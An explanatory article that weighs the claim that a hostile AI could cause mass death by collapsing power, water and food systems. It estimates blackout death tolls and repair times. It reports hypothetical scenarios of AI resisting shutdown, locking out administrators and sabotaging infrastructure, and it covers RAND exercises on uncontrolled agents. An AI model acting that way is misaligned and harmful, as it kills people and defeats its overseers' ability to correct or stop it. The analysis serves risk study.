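# Mass death from deliberately collapsed power, food and water systems

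## The claim, and why modern populations depend on electricity

Modern populations depend on a small set of critical systems: electricity, water and sewage, fuel, transport, communications and industrial food supply. Some people who warn about artificial intelligence (AI) argue that a hostile AI could kill very large numbers of people by shutting these systems down and keeping them down. The AI would need no new weapon, they argue, because billions of people can eat, drink and stay warm only while machines run almost continuously. If the machines stopped, people would die of thirst, infection, cold and hunger.

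The argument is that an AI system could shut down power, water and food systems over a wide area and prevent their repair, and that a great many of the people cut off would then die. Security specialists disagree about the first claim. The second can be examined without a view on AI, because storms, wars and sieges have already cut populations off from power, water and food, and researchers have tried to count the dead.

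### Who has made the claim, and in what form

The idea reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, announced his resignation. *How AI Could Kill Us All* (Klare, 2026) quotes his warning that AI's developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. Coxon spoke of systems that could "hack anything" but described no particular route to mass death. He later wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios," according to the Associated Press report *How AI could put humanity at risk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

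Journalists supplied the scenarios. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, published the day after Coxon's announcement, lists a cyberattack that "cripples humanity's infrastructure" among the things a rogue AI might attempt, along with biological weapons and the seizure of political power. A New York Post article, relayed by the Croatian daily 24sata in *Scenarij sudnjeg dana*, names the most services: the grid, the water supply, mobile phones, traffic lights, gas stations and cash machines. The Associated Press was more restrained, writing that attacks on grids, water and transport "might not spell the end of humanity but could cause chaos and lives lost." Neither Axios nor the Associated Press gave a death toll for the scenario or said how long the services would have to stay off.

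In October the Hungarian news site Origo warned in *Áram nélkül, éhezve, káoszban* (2026) that disrupted food and water supplies could cause a grave global crisis without any direct attack. *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists who developed the methods behind current AI, warned that a Chernobyl-style AI catastrophe is only a matter of time. The comparison is modest by the standards of this debate, since the 1986 reactor accident was a regional disaster and the Soviet state went on functioning for another five years.

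The longer written arguments are older and rely less on infrastructure than the press accounts might suggest. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, come closest to the strong form of the claim. They write that AI-enhanced cyberattacks could be "potentially deadly for the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure for survival." The billions are the people who depend on the services, and the paper does not estimate how many of them would die. The passage is part of a discussion of war between states, where humans choose the targets, and its one real case is a 2015 Russian attack that left over 200,000 Ukrainians without power for several hours.

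An article by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours lists an attack on "things humans need to survive, like water, food, or oxygen" as one of several ways an AI might acquire the power to threaten destruction. The AI could use that threat as leverage to make people obey. Neither of the article's two full catastrophe scenarios ends in hunger or thirst. In one, AI systems disempower people through some mixture of cyberwarfare, autonomous weapons and hired or coerced helpers. In the other, a single system secretly manufactures a weapon, perhaps a biological or chemical one.

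In his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky calculates that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Those copies might earn money, recruit human allies and infiltrate computer systems until they could "disable or control most others' equipment." This is a path to military victory, but Karnofsky does not argue that the collapse of power, water or food systems would be enough to bring it about, and he describes civilization as "pretty robust."

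Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, describes a scenario in which humans cause the collapse themselves. AI systems do serious harm, people try to switch them off, and the systems respond by taking over the internet. Humans could then stop the AI only by shutting down the internet. According to Mint's *AI could hold humanity hostage to survive*, Russell estimates that "thousands or even millions of people might die because supply chains would collapse."

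### What electricity does

A reader commenting on the 80,000 Hours scenarios objected that the AI would lose an open war because "it needs electricity to live and we don't." The point about the AI is serious, since a system that switched off the world's grids would have to keep some power for itself. Humans as a species can live without electricity, but most people now alive could not. About 1.6 billion people were alive in 1900, when few homes had electric light. More than eight billion are alive now, over half of them in towns and cities, and the systems that supply their food and water depend on a working grid.

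Water supply is the most direct example of this dependence. Electric pumps raise water from rivers and wells, push it through treatment works and lift it into towers or hilltop reservoirs, from which gravity carries it to the tap. The stored water keeps taps running for some hours, perhaps a day, after the pumps stop. People on the upper floors of tall buildings lose their supply sooner, because it depends on a separate pump in the basement. As pressure falls, dirty groundwater can seep into the pipes through leaks, so the water that reaches the tap may be unsafe to drink without boiling, which takes fuel.

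Sewage flows downhill where the land allows, and pumping stations lift it elsewhere. When the pumps lose power, sewage backs up into buildings or spills into streets and rivers. Treatment plants also need electricity, mostly to blow air through tanks where bacteria break down the waste. A sewage failure in one town can contaminate the drinking water of towns downstream.

Fuel supplies also depend on electricity. A gas station may have thousands of gallons in its underground tanks and be unable to sell any, because its pumps are electric. Refineries and many pipelines need power too. Hospitals, waterworks and telephone exchanges keep diesel generators for emergencies, but once the stored fuel runs out, they depend on deliveries by trucks that also need diesel. Most gas furnaces and boilers rely on electric fans, pumps or controls, so a house with plenty of gas can still go cold.

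Food depends on power at nearly every stage between the farm and the kitchen. Without power, a closed refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. Warehouses and supermarkets also need refrigeration, and they use computers to decide what to reorder and when. PJ Media's *33 Countries Are Telling Their Citizens to Stockpile Supplies As Threats Multiply* (2026) puts commercial food supplies at a few days to a couple of weeks of normal demand. It is a political commentary and gives no source for the figure, so it deserves little weight beyond the general point that shops hold little food. Grain stores hold much more, but the grain has to be milled and transported before people in cities can eat it.

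Payments and communications link the other systems. Card terminals, cash machines and bank computers stop without power or a network connection, so stocked shops may be unable to sell their goods. Mobile phone masts usually have batteries that last for hours, and some have generators. Once the batteries and generators run out, people cannot call an ambulance, utilities cannot easily direct repair crews, and governments have trouble telling people where to find water.

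Of the ways a power failure reduces the food supply, the loss of fertilizer takes the longest. Factories make nitrogen fertilizer by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen, usually taken from natural gas, at high temperature and pressure. They need a steady supply of gas, and of electricity for compressors, pumps and controls. When a plant shuts down, crop yields fall at the next harvest or the one after it.

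Many of these links run in both directions. Power stations need fuel deliveries and cooling water, and grid engineers need phones, roads, food and wages. When one system fails, others that depend on it fail too, which can slow the repair of the first. Engineers call this a cascading failure. Dependence also varies greatly from place to place. Several hundred million people have no electricity at home, and a subsistence farming household that draws water with a hand pump would lose far less in the first month than a family on the twentieth floor of an apartment block.

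### Mass casualties, the collapse of states, and extinction

Public argument about AI catastrophe often conflates different outcomes. As Axios noted, some people who talk about "doom" mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilization or a loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct or stop AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term existential risk for any catastrophe from which humanity could not recover, including a permanent dystopia, which need not kill anyone.

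When critical systems collapse, it is useful to distinguish between mass casualties, state collapse and human extinction. A state collapses when its government can no longer keep order, collect taxes and provide services, which can happen with or without mass death. Tens of millions of people starved to death in China between 1959 and 1961 while the Communist government stayed firmly in power. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and death rates in Russia rose afterwards, but nothing on the scale of the Chinese famine followed.

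Extinction goes far beyond mass death. If 99.9 percent of the world's people died, about eight million would remain, roughly the population of New York City. It is disputed whether a collapse of infrastructure could kill the survivors too. Researchers who examined several AI extinction scenarios for Scientific American called each one "immensely challenging to carry out" and concluded that an AI would have to adopt extinction as an objective and gain control of the physical systems that could cause it. A scenario that falls well short of extinction could still be the worst disaster in history, so an argument that extinction is unlikely does not show that mass death is unlikely.

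### What the number of deaths depends on

The number of people who die when services stop depends mainly on how large an area is affected, how completely the services stop, how long they stay off, and how much relief arrives from outside.

The 2015 Ukrainian blackout affected part of one country for a few hours, and the towns around it kept working. Researchers call the opposite extreme global catastrophic infrastructure loss, a worldwide loss of electricity and of the industry that runs on it. The larger the affected region, the less of the world is left to send help, and in a global collapse no unaffected region remains. A partial outage is less dangerous than a complete one because even a few hours of power a day can fill water towers and recharge phones. Danger also grows with duration. Stocks of different supplies run out at different times, so the tenth week without power is far more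 dangerous than the first.

Household supplies let people wait longer for relief. PJ Media reports that Britain has urged households to keep nine liters of bottled water and three days of food. That is sensible for a regional emergency, when help might take a few days to arrive, but it would make little difference in an outage lasting months.

Simple accounting ties the four quantities together:

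Deaths = the sum, over all groups, of (people exposed × added death rate × duration) − lives saved by relief

The number of people exposed depends on the area affected. How far the death rate rises above normal depends on how complete the failure is, the weather, and people's age and health. For example, suppose a city of one million people loses power and piped water for a month.

| Group | People | Added deaths per 1,000 people per month | Deaths in one month |
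|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who need dialysis or powered equipment | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |
| Other people over 75 | 80,000 | 5 | 400 |
| Everyone else | 919,000 | 0.2 | 184 |

The total is 984. If evacuation and emergency supplies save 300 of those people, about 680 die.

If the outage lasts six months, the patients' monthly death rate has to be applied each month to those still alive, which gives about 950 deaths among the 1,000 patients. Multiplying the rate by six would give 2,400, which is impossible. The rate for everyone else will not stay at 0.2 either. If food ran out and that rate rose to 50 per 1,000 per month, this group alone would lose about 46,000 people in a month. Most deaths in a short outage are therefore among the sick and the old, but the toll of a very long one depends almost entirely on what happens to healthy people once food and clean water are gone. A billion deaths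 would be about one person in eight worldwide, and no group of patients is nearly that large.

### Excess deaths

The added death rate is hard to observe because people die all the time, and most death certificates in a disaster list ordinary causes. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths, the number of deaths above what they would expect for that place and season without the disaster.

Suppose 100 people die in a town in an ordinary January. One year the power fails for a week and 130 people die that month, an excess of 30. Doctors might list the outage as a cause on only six death certificates, such as those for deaths from hypothermia or from carbon monoxide produced by a generator running indoors. The other 24 died of heart attacks, pneumonia and falls, and nothing in their individual records distinguishes them from the people who would have died anyway.

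The expected number is only an estimate, and in a town this size chance alone will often move the January count by ten in either direction. A month with 130 deaths stands out, but a month with 108 would not, even if the outage had killed eight people. The excess also depends on the period chosen. Suppose only 92 people die in February, because some of those who died in January were already close to death. The excess over the two months is then 22, down from 30 for January alone.

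A long collapse would make it harder to estimate both how many people died and how many would have died anyway. Clerks might stop registering deaths, and people would leave for places where nobody had counted them before, so researchers would have to rely on household surveys, as they do in wars and famines. They would also have to subtract the deaths expected without the collapse. About 60 million people die worldwide in an ordinary year, and a count of all deaths during a year without power would include most of the people who would have died anyway.

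## Whether an AI could cause a long collapse and prevent repair

The death toll depends heavily on how long an outage lasts, so to cause mass death this way, an AI would have to cut off power or water to a huge population and then stop engineers from restoring it. Public discussion and the most careful estimate of how hard the task would be both focus mostly on the outage itself.

### The size of the attack

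*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a 2026 paper by the AI policy research group GovAI, estimates that a blackout would have to affect around 100 million people for roughly a week to cause $100 billion in economic damage. That is about ten thousand times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far.

Blackouts can be compared in person-hours, the number of people without power multiplied by the hours they spend without it. The 2015 attack in Ukraine cut off over 200,000 people for several hours, or about 1.2 million person-hours if "several" means six. A hundred million people without power for a week (168 hours) would make 16.8 billion person-hours, 14,000 times as much. The Ukrainian figure is rough, partly because utilities count customers, and one customer may be a household of several people. If the blackout reached 500,000 people, the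 ratio would still be 5,600.

The same arithmetic gives a sense of how far warnings about mass death go beyond GovAI's case.

| Blackout | People without power | Duration | Person-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 200,000 | 6 hours (assumed) | 1.2 million |
| The $100 billion attack | 100 million | 1 week | 16.8 billion |
| The whole United States | 340 million | 1 year | 3 trillion |
| The whole world | 8 billion | 1 year | 70 trillion |

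A year without power across the United States would be nearly 180 times larger than GovAI's $100 billion attack scenario. A year without power worldwide would be more than 4,000 times larger, which is almost as great as the ratio between GovAI's scenario and the Ukrainian attack. Studies of large blackouts usually consider events close in size to the one in the second row. For example, 93 million Americans lose power in a scenario from Lloyd's of London and the University of Cambridge, as summarized by Insurance Journal.

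GovAI examined two ways attackers might cause the $100 billion blackout and concluded that they are limited by the operational capacity to combine many different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of sites, not by any single narrow technical obstacle. This matters for forecasting because organizational limits usually give way more slowly than technical ones. A technical obstacle can disappear overnight if one person solves the problem and shares the answer, whereas each additional site adds work and another chance of a mistake.

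GovAI therefore argues that the $100 billion scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed around it. An AI that let people with little skill carry out such an attack would probably create more serious dangers in other fields. The most capable states may already be able to carry one out, but the prospect of retaliation appears to restrain them outside wartime. GovAI considers attacks that cause $10 billion in damage qualitatively easier and suggests they may be a more useful warning threshold. If damage rises in proportion to person-hours, even a $10 billion attack would be about 1,400 times the size of the Ukrainian one.

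The analysis is about people who misuse AI, and some of its reasons for reassurance do not apply to an AI that nobody controls. Such an AI would have no cities to lose in a retaliatory strike. It would need electricity for the computers it runs on, but nobody knows whether the risk of losing it would restrain the AI as fear of war restrains governments.

### The attacks of 2026

Attackers in 2026 reached many sites at once but did little lasting damage at most of them. In July they interfered with more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) dates the attack to July 26 and 27. The clearest loss of service was in the city of Braham, where officials asked residents to use less water until treatment resumed. WaterWorld's *Multiple Minnesota water utilities investigate coordinated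 cyberattack* reports that Braham's plant was offline for nearly two hours and suffered no physical damage, but it dates the outage to July 13. Other towns kept water flowing by running their systems by hand.

ABC News' *Minnesota water systems hit with cyberattack, state officials say* (2026) also reported that by July 28 the state knew of no active request for residents to change their drinking-water use. In Gokmen's *Cyberattack targets water systems in more than 30 Minnesota communities* (2026), a state official credits the response with preventing a worse outcome. He was judging his own agency's work, and the agency told The Hacker News that it was still finding out how many systems had their operations disrupted. Investigators had not determined who was responsible.

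On August 19, five US agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, warned that attackers were using AI against industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and other machinery. The agencies said the attacks could cause equipment damage, safety incidents and cascading effects, according to SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*. Executives at security companies told SC Media that small utilities lack the staff and money to defend themselves. Their companies sell security, but the claim is plausible for a water district where one employee looks after every computer.

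The harm up to that point was modest. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) reported that hackers had affected water pressure in some American towns, where officials told people to boil their water as a precaution. It also cited a Telegraph report that Iran-backed hackers had forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the country's wider power supply.

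On the night of October 11, a cyberattack disabled refrigeration in French supermarkets. Tahiti Infos' *Des supermarchés français touchés par une cyberattaque inédite de leurs installations frigorifiques* (2026) gave early counts of at least 300 stores in one group and 80 in another. The stores had to throw food away, and some equipment began to catch fire. The Business Times' *Hot and cold* later put the total at 700. Investigators have not confirmed that AI played any part.

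A second wave followed on November 2. The New Indian Express' *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) reports that it affected shops from Sweden to Portugal. The numbers in each chain were small. Carrefour's Belgian branch told The Business Times that the attack had affected 15 of its 700 outlets. In *Cyberattacks hit supermarket fridges across Europe, causing food losses*, a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, the head of a Belgian refrigeration firm describes working through the night to deal with the affected units. Reuters could not establish who was behind the November attacks or whether they were linked to the French one. Shoppers in the Netherlands faced worse disruption in October, when a cyberattack left shelves in Ahold Delhaize stores empty for days.

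The United States then had more than a week of failures in November, including a daylong Microsoft outage, an hours-long nationwide halt to flights, and trouble with bank transactions. *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* (Skinner, 2026) reports that officials had found no evidence of coordination or malice behind the wider string of disruptions. *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack* (Matthews) quotes Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI cyber official, as calling that week "a mixture of attacks and outages." She attributed the outages to security updates that companies had rushed out with too little testing. If she is right, some of the disruption came from efforts to defend against AI-assisted hackers rather than directly from attacks.

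None of these events came near the scale of GovAI's scenario. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that the country had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid, but that a senior US energy official said in March that the threat was "escalating and intensifying." In June the acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency for civilian cyber defense, said that major disruptions to critical infrastructure were inevitable. *Major critical infrastructure disruptions are inevitable, acting CISA chief says* (Geller, 2026) also describes a shift in US policy over recent years from preventing attacks toward recovering from them.

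### Whether many AI agents would remove the limit

If a shortage of organized, skilled people protects the grid, AI agents look like an obvious way to end that shortage. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, argues that skilled labor has been the main limit on the volume of cyberattacks and that frontier AI is removing that limit. If Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies of one system is anywhere near right, labor would become almost free. The copies would also start with the same knowledge and need no salaries or sleep.

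The evidence from 2026 supports part of this. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time, cost and expertise an attacker needs but had not fundamentally changed how attackers get in. The best-described case is a campaign against Mexican government bodies, including a water utility that serves the Monterrey region. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the security firm Dragos found that the intruders had used commercial AI models to speed up work with publicly available methods, but found no evidence that they had compromised the systems that run the water supply.

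However, inexpensive labor doesn't guarantee successful coordination. The Minnesota attackers reached dozens of systems in two days, within GovAI's range of dozens to hundreds, and most customers kept their water. The French attack spread further, to hundreds of shops, but had the same kind of effect in each. Neither attack shows that anyone can coordinate many different actions in many places to cause one lasting failure.

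An attacker would also have to stay hidden while preparing. Suppose that defenders have a 2 percent chance of discovering the work at any one site before the attack begins. Over 100 sites, the chance that they discover nothing is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent. One discovery would warn defenders but might not stop the work at the other sites. AI agents might be more careful than human hackers, which would lower the 2 percent. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a defender who recognized one agent could then recognize the others.

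Defenses against AI agents would also change. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) describes an AI model from Argonne National Laboratory and its partners that, according to its developers, ran grid computations in demonstrations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Faster computation does not prevent outages by itself, but it could help operators see sooner which parts of a damaged network they can safely reconnect.

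Large numbers of capable agents would probably weaken the limit that GovAI identified, and a future system might remove it, though no public evidence shows that any system has. Even without that limit, the result would be a blackout of about a week, and whether it lasted a year would depend on repair.

### Why repair matters more than the first failure

Person-hours measure the size of a blackout but are a poor guide to deaths. In GovAI's scenario, 100 million people lose power for a week, which comes to 16.8 billion person-hours. The total would be the same if 1.9 million people lost power for a year. Most of the 100 million would get through the week on household supplies, but the 1.9 million would soon need supplies from elsewhere to survive.

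After a total blackout, engineers have to restart the grid in steps, because most large power stations need electricity from the grid before they can start. They begin with stations that can start on their own, use them to supply small areas and start other stations, and then connect those areas. Supply has to match demand throughout, so neighborhoods get their power back gradually. This is slow, but some hospitals and waterworks may have electricity long before the last house does.

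A simple model shows how the length of an outage depends on repair. Suppose that 200 sites have failed and crews can fix 10 a day. If nothing else breaks, they finish in 20 days. If 5 more sites fail every day, the crews gain only 5 a day and need 40 days:

Days to full repair = failed sites ÷ (repairs per day − new failures per day)

With 8 new failures a day the job takes 100 days, and with 10 it never ends. If crews from other regions double the number of repairs to 20 a day, the job takes about 17 days even with 8 new failures a day. Extra help matters most when the crews are barely keeping ahead. Real sites differ, and engineers would start with those that serve the most people, so most customers would wait less than in this model.

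Separate grids limit how far one failure can spread. Andrew Faulhaber, in CSIS's *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, notes that the continental United States has three independent grids, fed by more than 7,000 power plants. A cascading failure in one would not normally pull down the other two, which could then send help. Australia and Iceland run grids with no connection to any neighbor. Separation offers less protection against an attacker who can reach several grids through computers, but a worldwide blackout would still require many separate failures, and local engineers could work to end each one.

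Manual operation shortened the incidents in Minnesota, where staff could open valves and run pumps without the automatic controls. It works best for small systems and depends on staff who still know how to do it. A large grid is much harder to run by hand for long, because operators must continuously balance supply and demand over great distances.

Physical damage takes longer to repair than a software fault. Manufacturers build some heavy grid equipment to order, and a replacement can take many months to arrive, so a utility with a spare in storage may save most of a year. Repair crews are easier to share than equipment. American utilities routinely send crews to one another after storms, and Ukrainian crews have repeatedly restored power between missile strikes.

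The National Infrastructure Advisory Council, which advises the US president, observed in a 2018 study of a catastrophic outage that a hospital given priority for power might still be unable to work without water and sewage services. As Skinner notes, the council also found that planners did not understand well enough how sectors depend on one another, or how long each could run without electricity. Without that knowledge, planners may send crews to the wrong place first. William Banks, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Skinner that a successful breach of part of the grid would leave customers without power for "days or weeks." This is an informal judgment about one breach and does not cover an opponent that keeps attacking.

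### What opposing repair would require

In the repair model, an AI that wanted to make the outage permanent would have to cause new failures everywhere at least as fast as crews could fix old ones, for as long as the crews kept working. It could surprise defenders only once, while their equipment was connected and running normally. After the first failures, they would know they were under attack and could disconnect machines from networks and station people at them.

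An AI can cause an outage through computers, but repair is largely physical work by people with trucks and tools. To stop that work directly, an AI would need physical force, either from machines it controls or from people willing to fight for it. An AI with that much force would already be close to winning a war. The claim that an AI could kill billions with no new weapon is therefore weakest at the repair stage, because keeping the power off for a year against determined opposition may require something like an army.

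However, an AI that disrupted phones or fuel deliveries might slow repairs without confronting a crew. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a milder case in which an AI locks out its administrators and continues optimizing, unaware that it is undermining the functions it was meant to serve. Operators pull systems offline, and the AI resists removal. To estimate the cost, the paper scales up Hurricane Sandy and Hurricane Maria as though each had struck the entire United States. Maria left Puerto Rico without electricity for months and did damage worth 87 percent of the territory's annual output. The comparison is useful for costs, but it could overstate or understate the damage, because a hurricane destroys power lines that a software fault would leave standing, while an AI could undo repairs.

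People might prolong the outage themselves. Emerson Brooking, a specialist in international security policy, told Skinner that responders to a major cyberattack would take more systems offline as a precaution, and that fixing one system can knock out others that depend on it. Russell's scenario, in which humans shut down the internet to stop an AI, is an extreme version of the same choice. Engineers who no longer trusted their control computers might leave a working network switched off for weeks while they checked it. This seems a more likely cause of a long outage than an AI that defeats every repair crew. However, the people responsible could end the outage as soon as they judged hunger and thirst to be more dangerous than the AI.

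The AI would have to keep some power stations running for its own computers while keeping the rest offline, and humans could try to cut those stations off. Until machines could do all the maintenance, it would also depend on human workers, who would need food.

One anonymous respondent to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, compared large attacks by AI agents to earthquakes. The respondent wrote that the attacks will be big and that people probably cannot fully prevent them, but that they are "likely recoverable if we prepare." This comparison assumes that the attacks would end, while in the strongest warnings they would continue.

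### How a government might respond

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises that the research organization RAND ran, starting in spring 2025, to see how American officials would handle uncontrolled AI agents. Each lasted two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government principals or staff, and the rest were analysts.

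In the exercise's opening scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, drones, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the country. Nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, participants learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

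The participants' choices depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to counter Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. They could not do both, and the fictional government needed a week to identify the attacker. That is as long as GovAI's entire blackout, and in a real outage people would use up their stores of food and water during that time.

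Many participants thought current capabilities were inadequate. Some concluded that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively once the agents had spread so widely. In every exercise, people tried to shut down the affected machines and found that they did not know which ones to choose, or whether the government could shut them down at all. They wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications, and a detailed plan written before the crisis.

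RAND's exercises assumed that the AI agents would succeed, so they are no evidence that agents could spread in this way. They are better evidence of how officials would respond, although a two-hour discussion among people who had never rehearsed the problem probably makes a government look less capable than it would be with its full staff at work. Faulhaber describes a similar weakness in the real arrangements. CISA coordinates the civilian response to a major cyberattack but lacks clear authority to direct other agencies, and the private companies that own most of the infrastructure generally have no duty to cooperate. He recommends a physical operations center where officials can meet, because the attack may have degraded the networks they would normally use.

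Whoever the attacker was, the RAND participants favored strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised. They were much less sure about large emergency shutdowns, which could themselves do serious harm. They asked for estimates of that harm, but nobody in the room could supply them.

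## Deaths in short blackouts, and patients who depend on power

Researchers have estimated deaths after several real blackouts. In Spain and Puerto Rico, their estimates were many times higher than the official counts.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the power failed across mainland Spain and Portugal. The outage lasted about ten hours and affected more than 50 million people. In *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025) looked for an effect on deaths using Spain's daily death-monitoring system. The system collects death notices from civil registries covering 94 percent of the population and compares each day's deaths with the number predicted by a statistical model. Spain had 20 fewer deaths than predicted on the day of the blackout, 84 more on April 29 and 83 more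 on April 30, a net excess of 147 deaths, or 4.2 percent, over the three days.

The 95 percent interval around that estimate runs from −35 to 330 excess deaths, so the researchers could not rule out that the blackout had caused no additional deaths. They also compared 162 three-day periods from the same weeks of six different years. Eleven had a larger excess than the blackout period, and several comparable excesses occurred in years without a blackout.

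A year later Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, studied both countries with a more careful method. They fitted three models to daily deaths since 2010 in 22 regions, allowing for temperature, season, day of the week and public holidays, and leaving out the worst weeks of COVID-19. They tested each model by predicting deaths in every week of early 2025 from earlier data alone, and kept the most accurate. They then used it to predict deaths for the week of the blackout as if the power had stayed on.

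The estimate for Spain was 167 excess deaths over the three days, with an interval of 28 to 300. Officials had confirmed seven. The interval excludes zero, so the blackout probably caused deaths, but the true number could be anywhere from four to more than forty times the official count. The paper gives the increase as 2.4 percent, although 167 is nearly 5 percent of the 3,483 deaths that Spain's monitoring system had expected over those days. Portugal had one confirmed death and no clear excess.

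Over the full week, the estimated excess in Spain falls to 72 deaths, with an interval of −202 to 319. The blackout may have brought forward the deaths of some very frail people by a few days, or the four additional days, when the power supply was normal, may mostly have added noise to the estimate. The researchers had no data on causes of death, so they could not tell which explanation was right. Konstantinoudis and Riou found that women aged 85 and older accounted for 98 of the 167 deaths, whereas García-García and colleagues found the largest excess among people aged 65 to 84.

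### New York, 2003

The blackout of August 14, 2003, affected 55 million people in the northeastern United States and Canada. It reached New York City at about 4:10 p.m., and power was not back across the whole city until the following evening, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. *Lights out* (Anderson and Bell, 2012) compared deaths in the city with a model that accounted for weather and season and was built on data from 1987 to 2005.

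Anderson and Bell estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths rose by 122 percent and deaths from disease by 25 percent. Because accidents normally cause few of the city's deaths, most of the excess deaths must have been from disease. The death rate stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August, so the blackout did not just hasten deaths that would have happened a few days later.

The temperature was in the 90s Fahrenheit, and heat probably contributed. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas* lists other explanations researchers have offered, including stopped elevators and subways, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

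### Puerto Rico, 2017

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on September 20, 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that by the end of the year the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. The official death count was 64.

The team, based mainly at Harvard, visited 3,299 randomly chosen households in early 2018 and asked who had died. Families reported 38 deaths between the hurricane and December 31. From these the team estimated 4,645 excess deaths across the island, with an interval of 793 to 8,498.

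The governor had meanwhile commissioned a study based on death records. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico* counted 16,608 deaths from September 2017 through February 2018. Its model predicted 13,633 without the hurricane, which leaves an excess of 2,975, with an interval of 2,658 to 3,290.

The estimates differ mainly because the Harvard survey was small. It covered 9,522 people, about one in 320 of the population, so each reported death added about 320 to the estimate for the island. The households reported 38 deaths, about 15 more than they would have had over the same months of a normal year, and the estimate of 4,645 is based on those 15. By chance, the count could easily have been 12 higher or lower, which would have changed the estimate by more than 3,800.

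The George Washington team avoided that problem by counting every registered death, but it had to work out how many people were still on the island. The population fell by about 8 percent in five months as people left. A model that ignored the departures would predict too many deaths for the smaller population and so underestimate the excess. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* directly compares death certificates with those of the previous year, and finds only 1,650 more over a similar period.

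The two studies also cover different periods. For September through December alone, George Washington's estimate is 2,098, which is less than half of Harvard's but well inside Harvard's confidence interval. The results are compatible, and the one based on death records is much more precise. However, Harvard's survey may have missed some deaths, because it could not capture those of people who lived alone and left nobody to interview (Harvard FXB Center, 2018). Adjusting for this raised Harvard's estimate to 5,740.

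According to the George Washington team, the official count was low because it included only deaths the storm caused directly, for example through flooding or collapsing buildings. Most doctors had no training in certifying deaths after a disaster, and some feared legal liability if they blamed the hurricane. In the Harvard survey, families attributed about a third of the deaths after the storm to delayed or interrupted medical care.

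The three disasters can be compared by dividing excess deaths by population and by time without power.

| Event | Population | Time without power | Excess deaths | Deaths per million people | Per million people per day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 48 million | 10 hours | 167 | 3.5 | 8 |
| New York City, 2003 | 8 million | About a day | 90 | 11 | 11 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 3.3 million | 84 days or more | 2,975 | 900 | 11 or less |

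The figures in the last column are close, even though the events differed greatly. This may be partly coincidence, since the Spanish figure could be anywhere between about 1 and 15, and the hurricane also destroyed homes and roads. If the rate stayed near 10 for a year, about 0.4 percent of the population would die. There is no reason to expect it to stay there in a wider collapse, because food, fuel and medical help kept arriving from outside in all three cases.

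### Ventilators and home oxygen

Anyone who cannot breathe without a ventilator will die within minutes if it stops. Portable ventilators have batteries that usually last several hours, and many people who use one at home need it only at night, so the danger varies greatly between users. There is no reliable worldwide count of home users, but in Europe in the early 2000s they numbered about seven in every 100,000 people, and the number has grown since. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite Portuguese press coverage of a woman on a ventilator who died during the 2025 blackout. The health minister asked for an investigation after her death.

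Home oxygen is much more common, with about 1.5 million users in the United States. Most have a concentrator, a machine that plugs into the wall and extracts oxygen from room air. A common size of backup cylinder lasts about five hours at a low flow rate. Some patients who need a high flow would die within hours or days of losing it, but many others would live much longer. In a British Medical Research Council trial published in 1981, 30 of 45 patients with severe lung disease who received no home oxygen died within five years, compared with 19 of 42 who received it.

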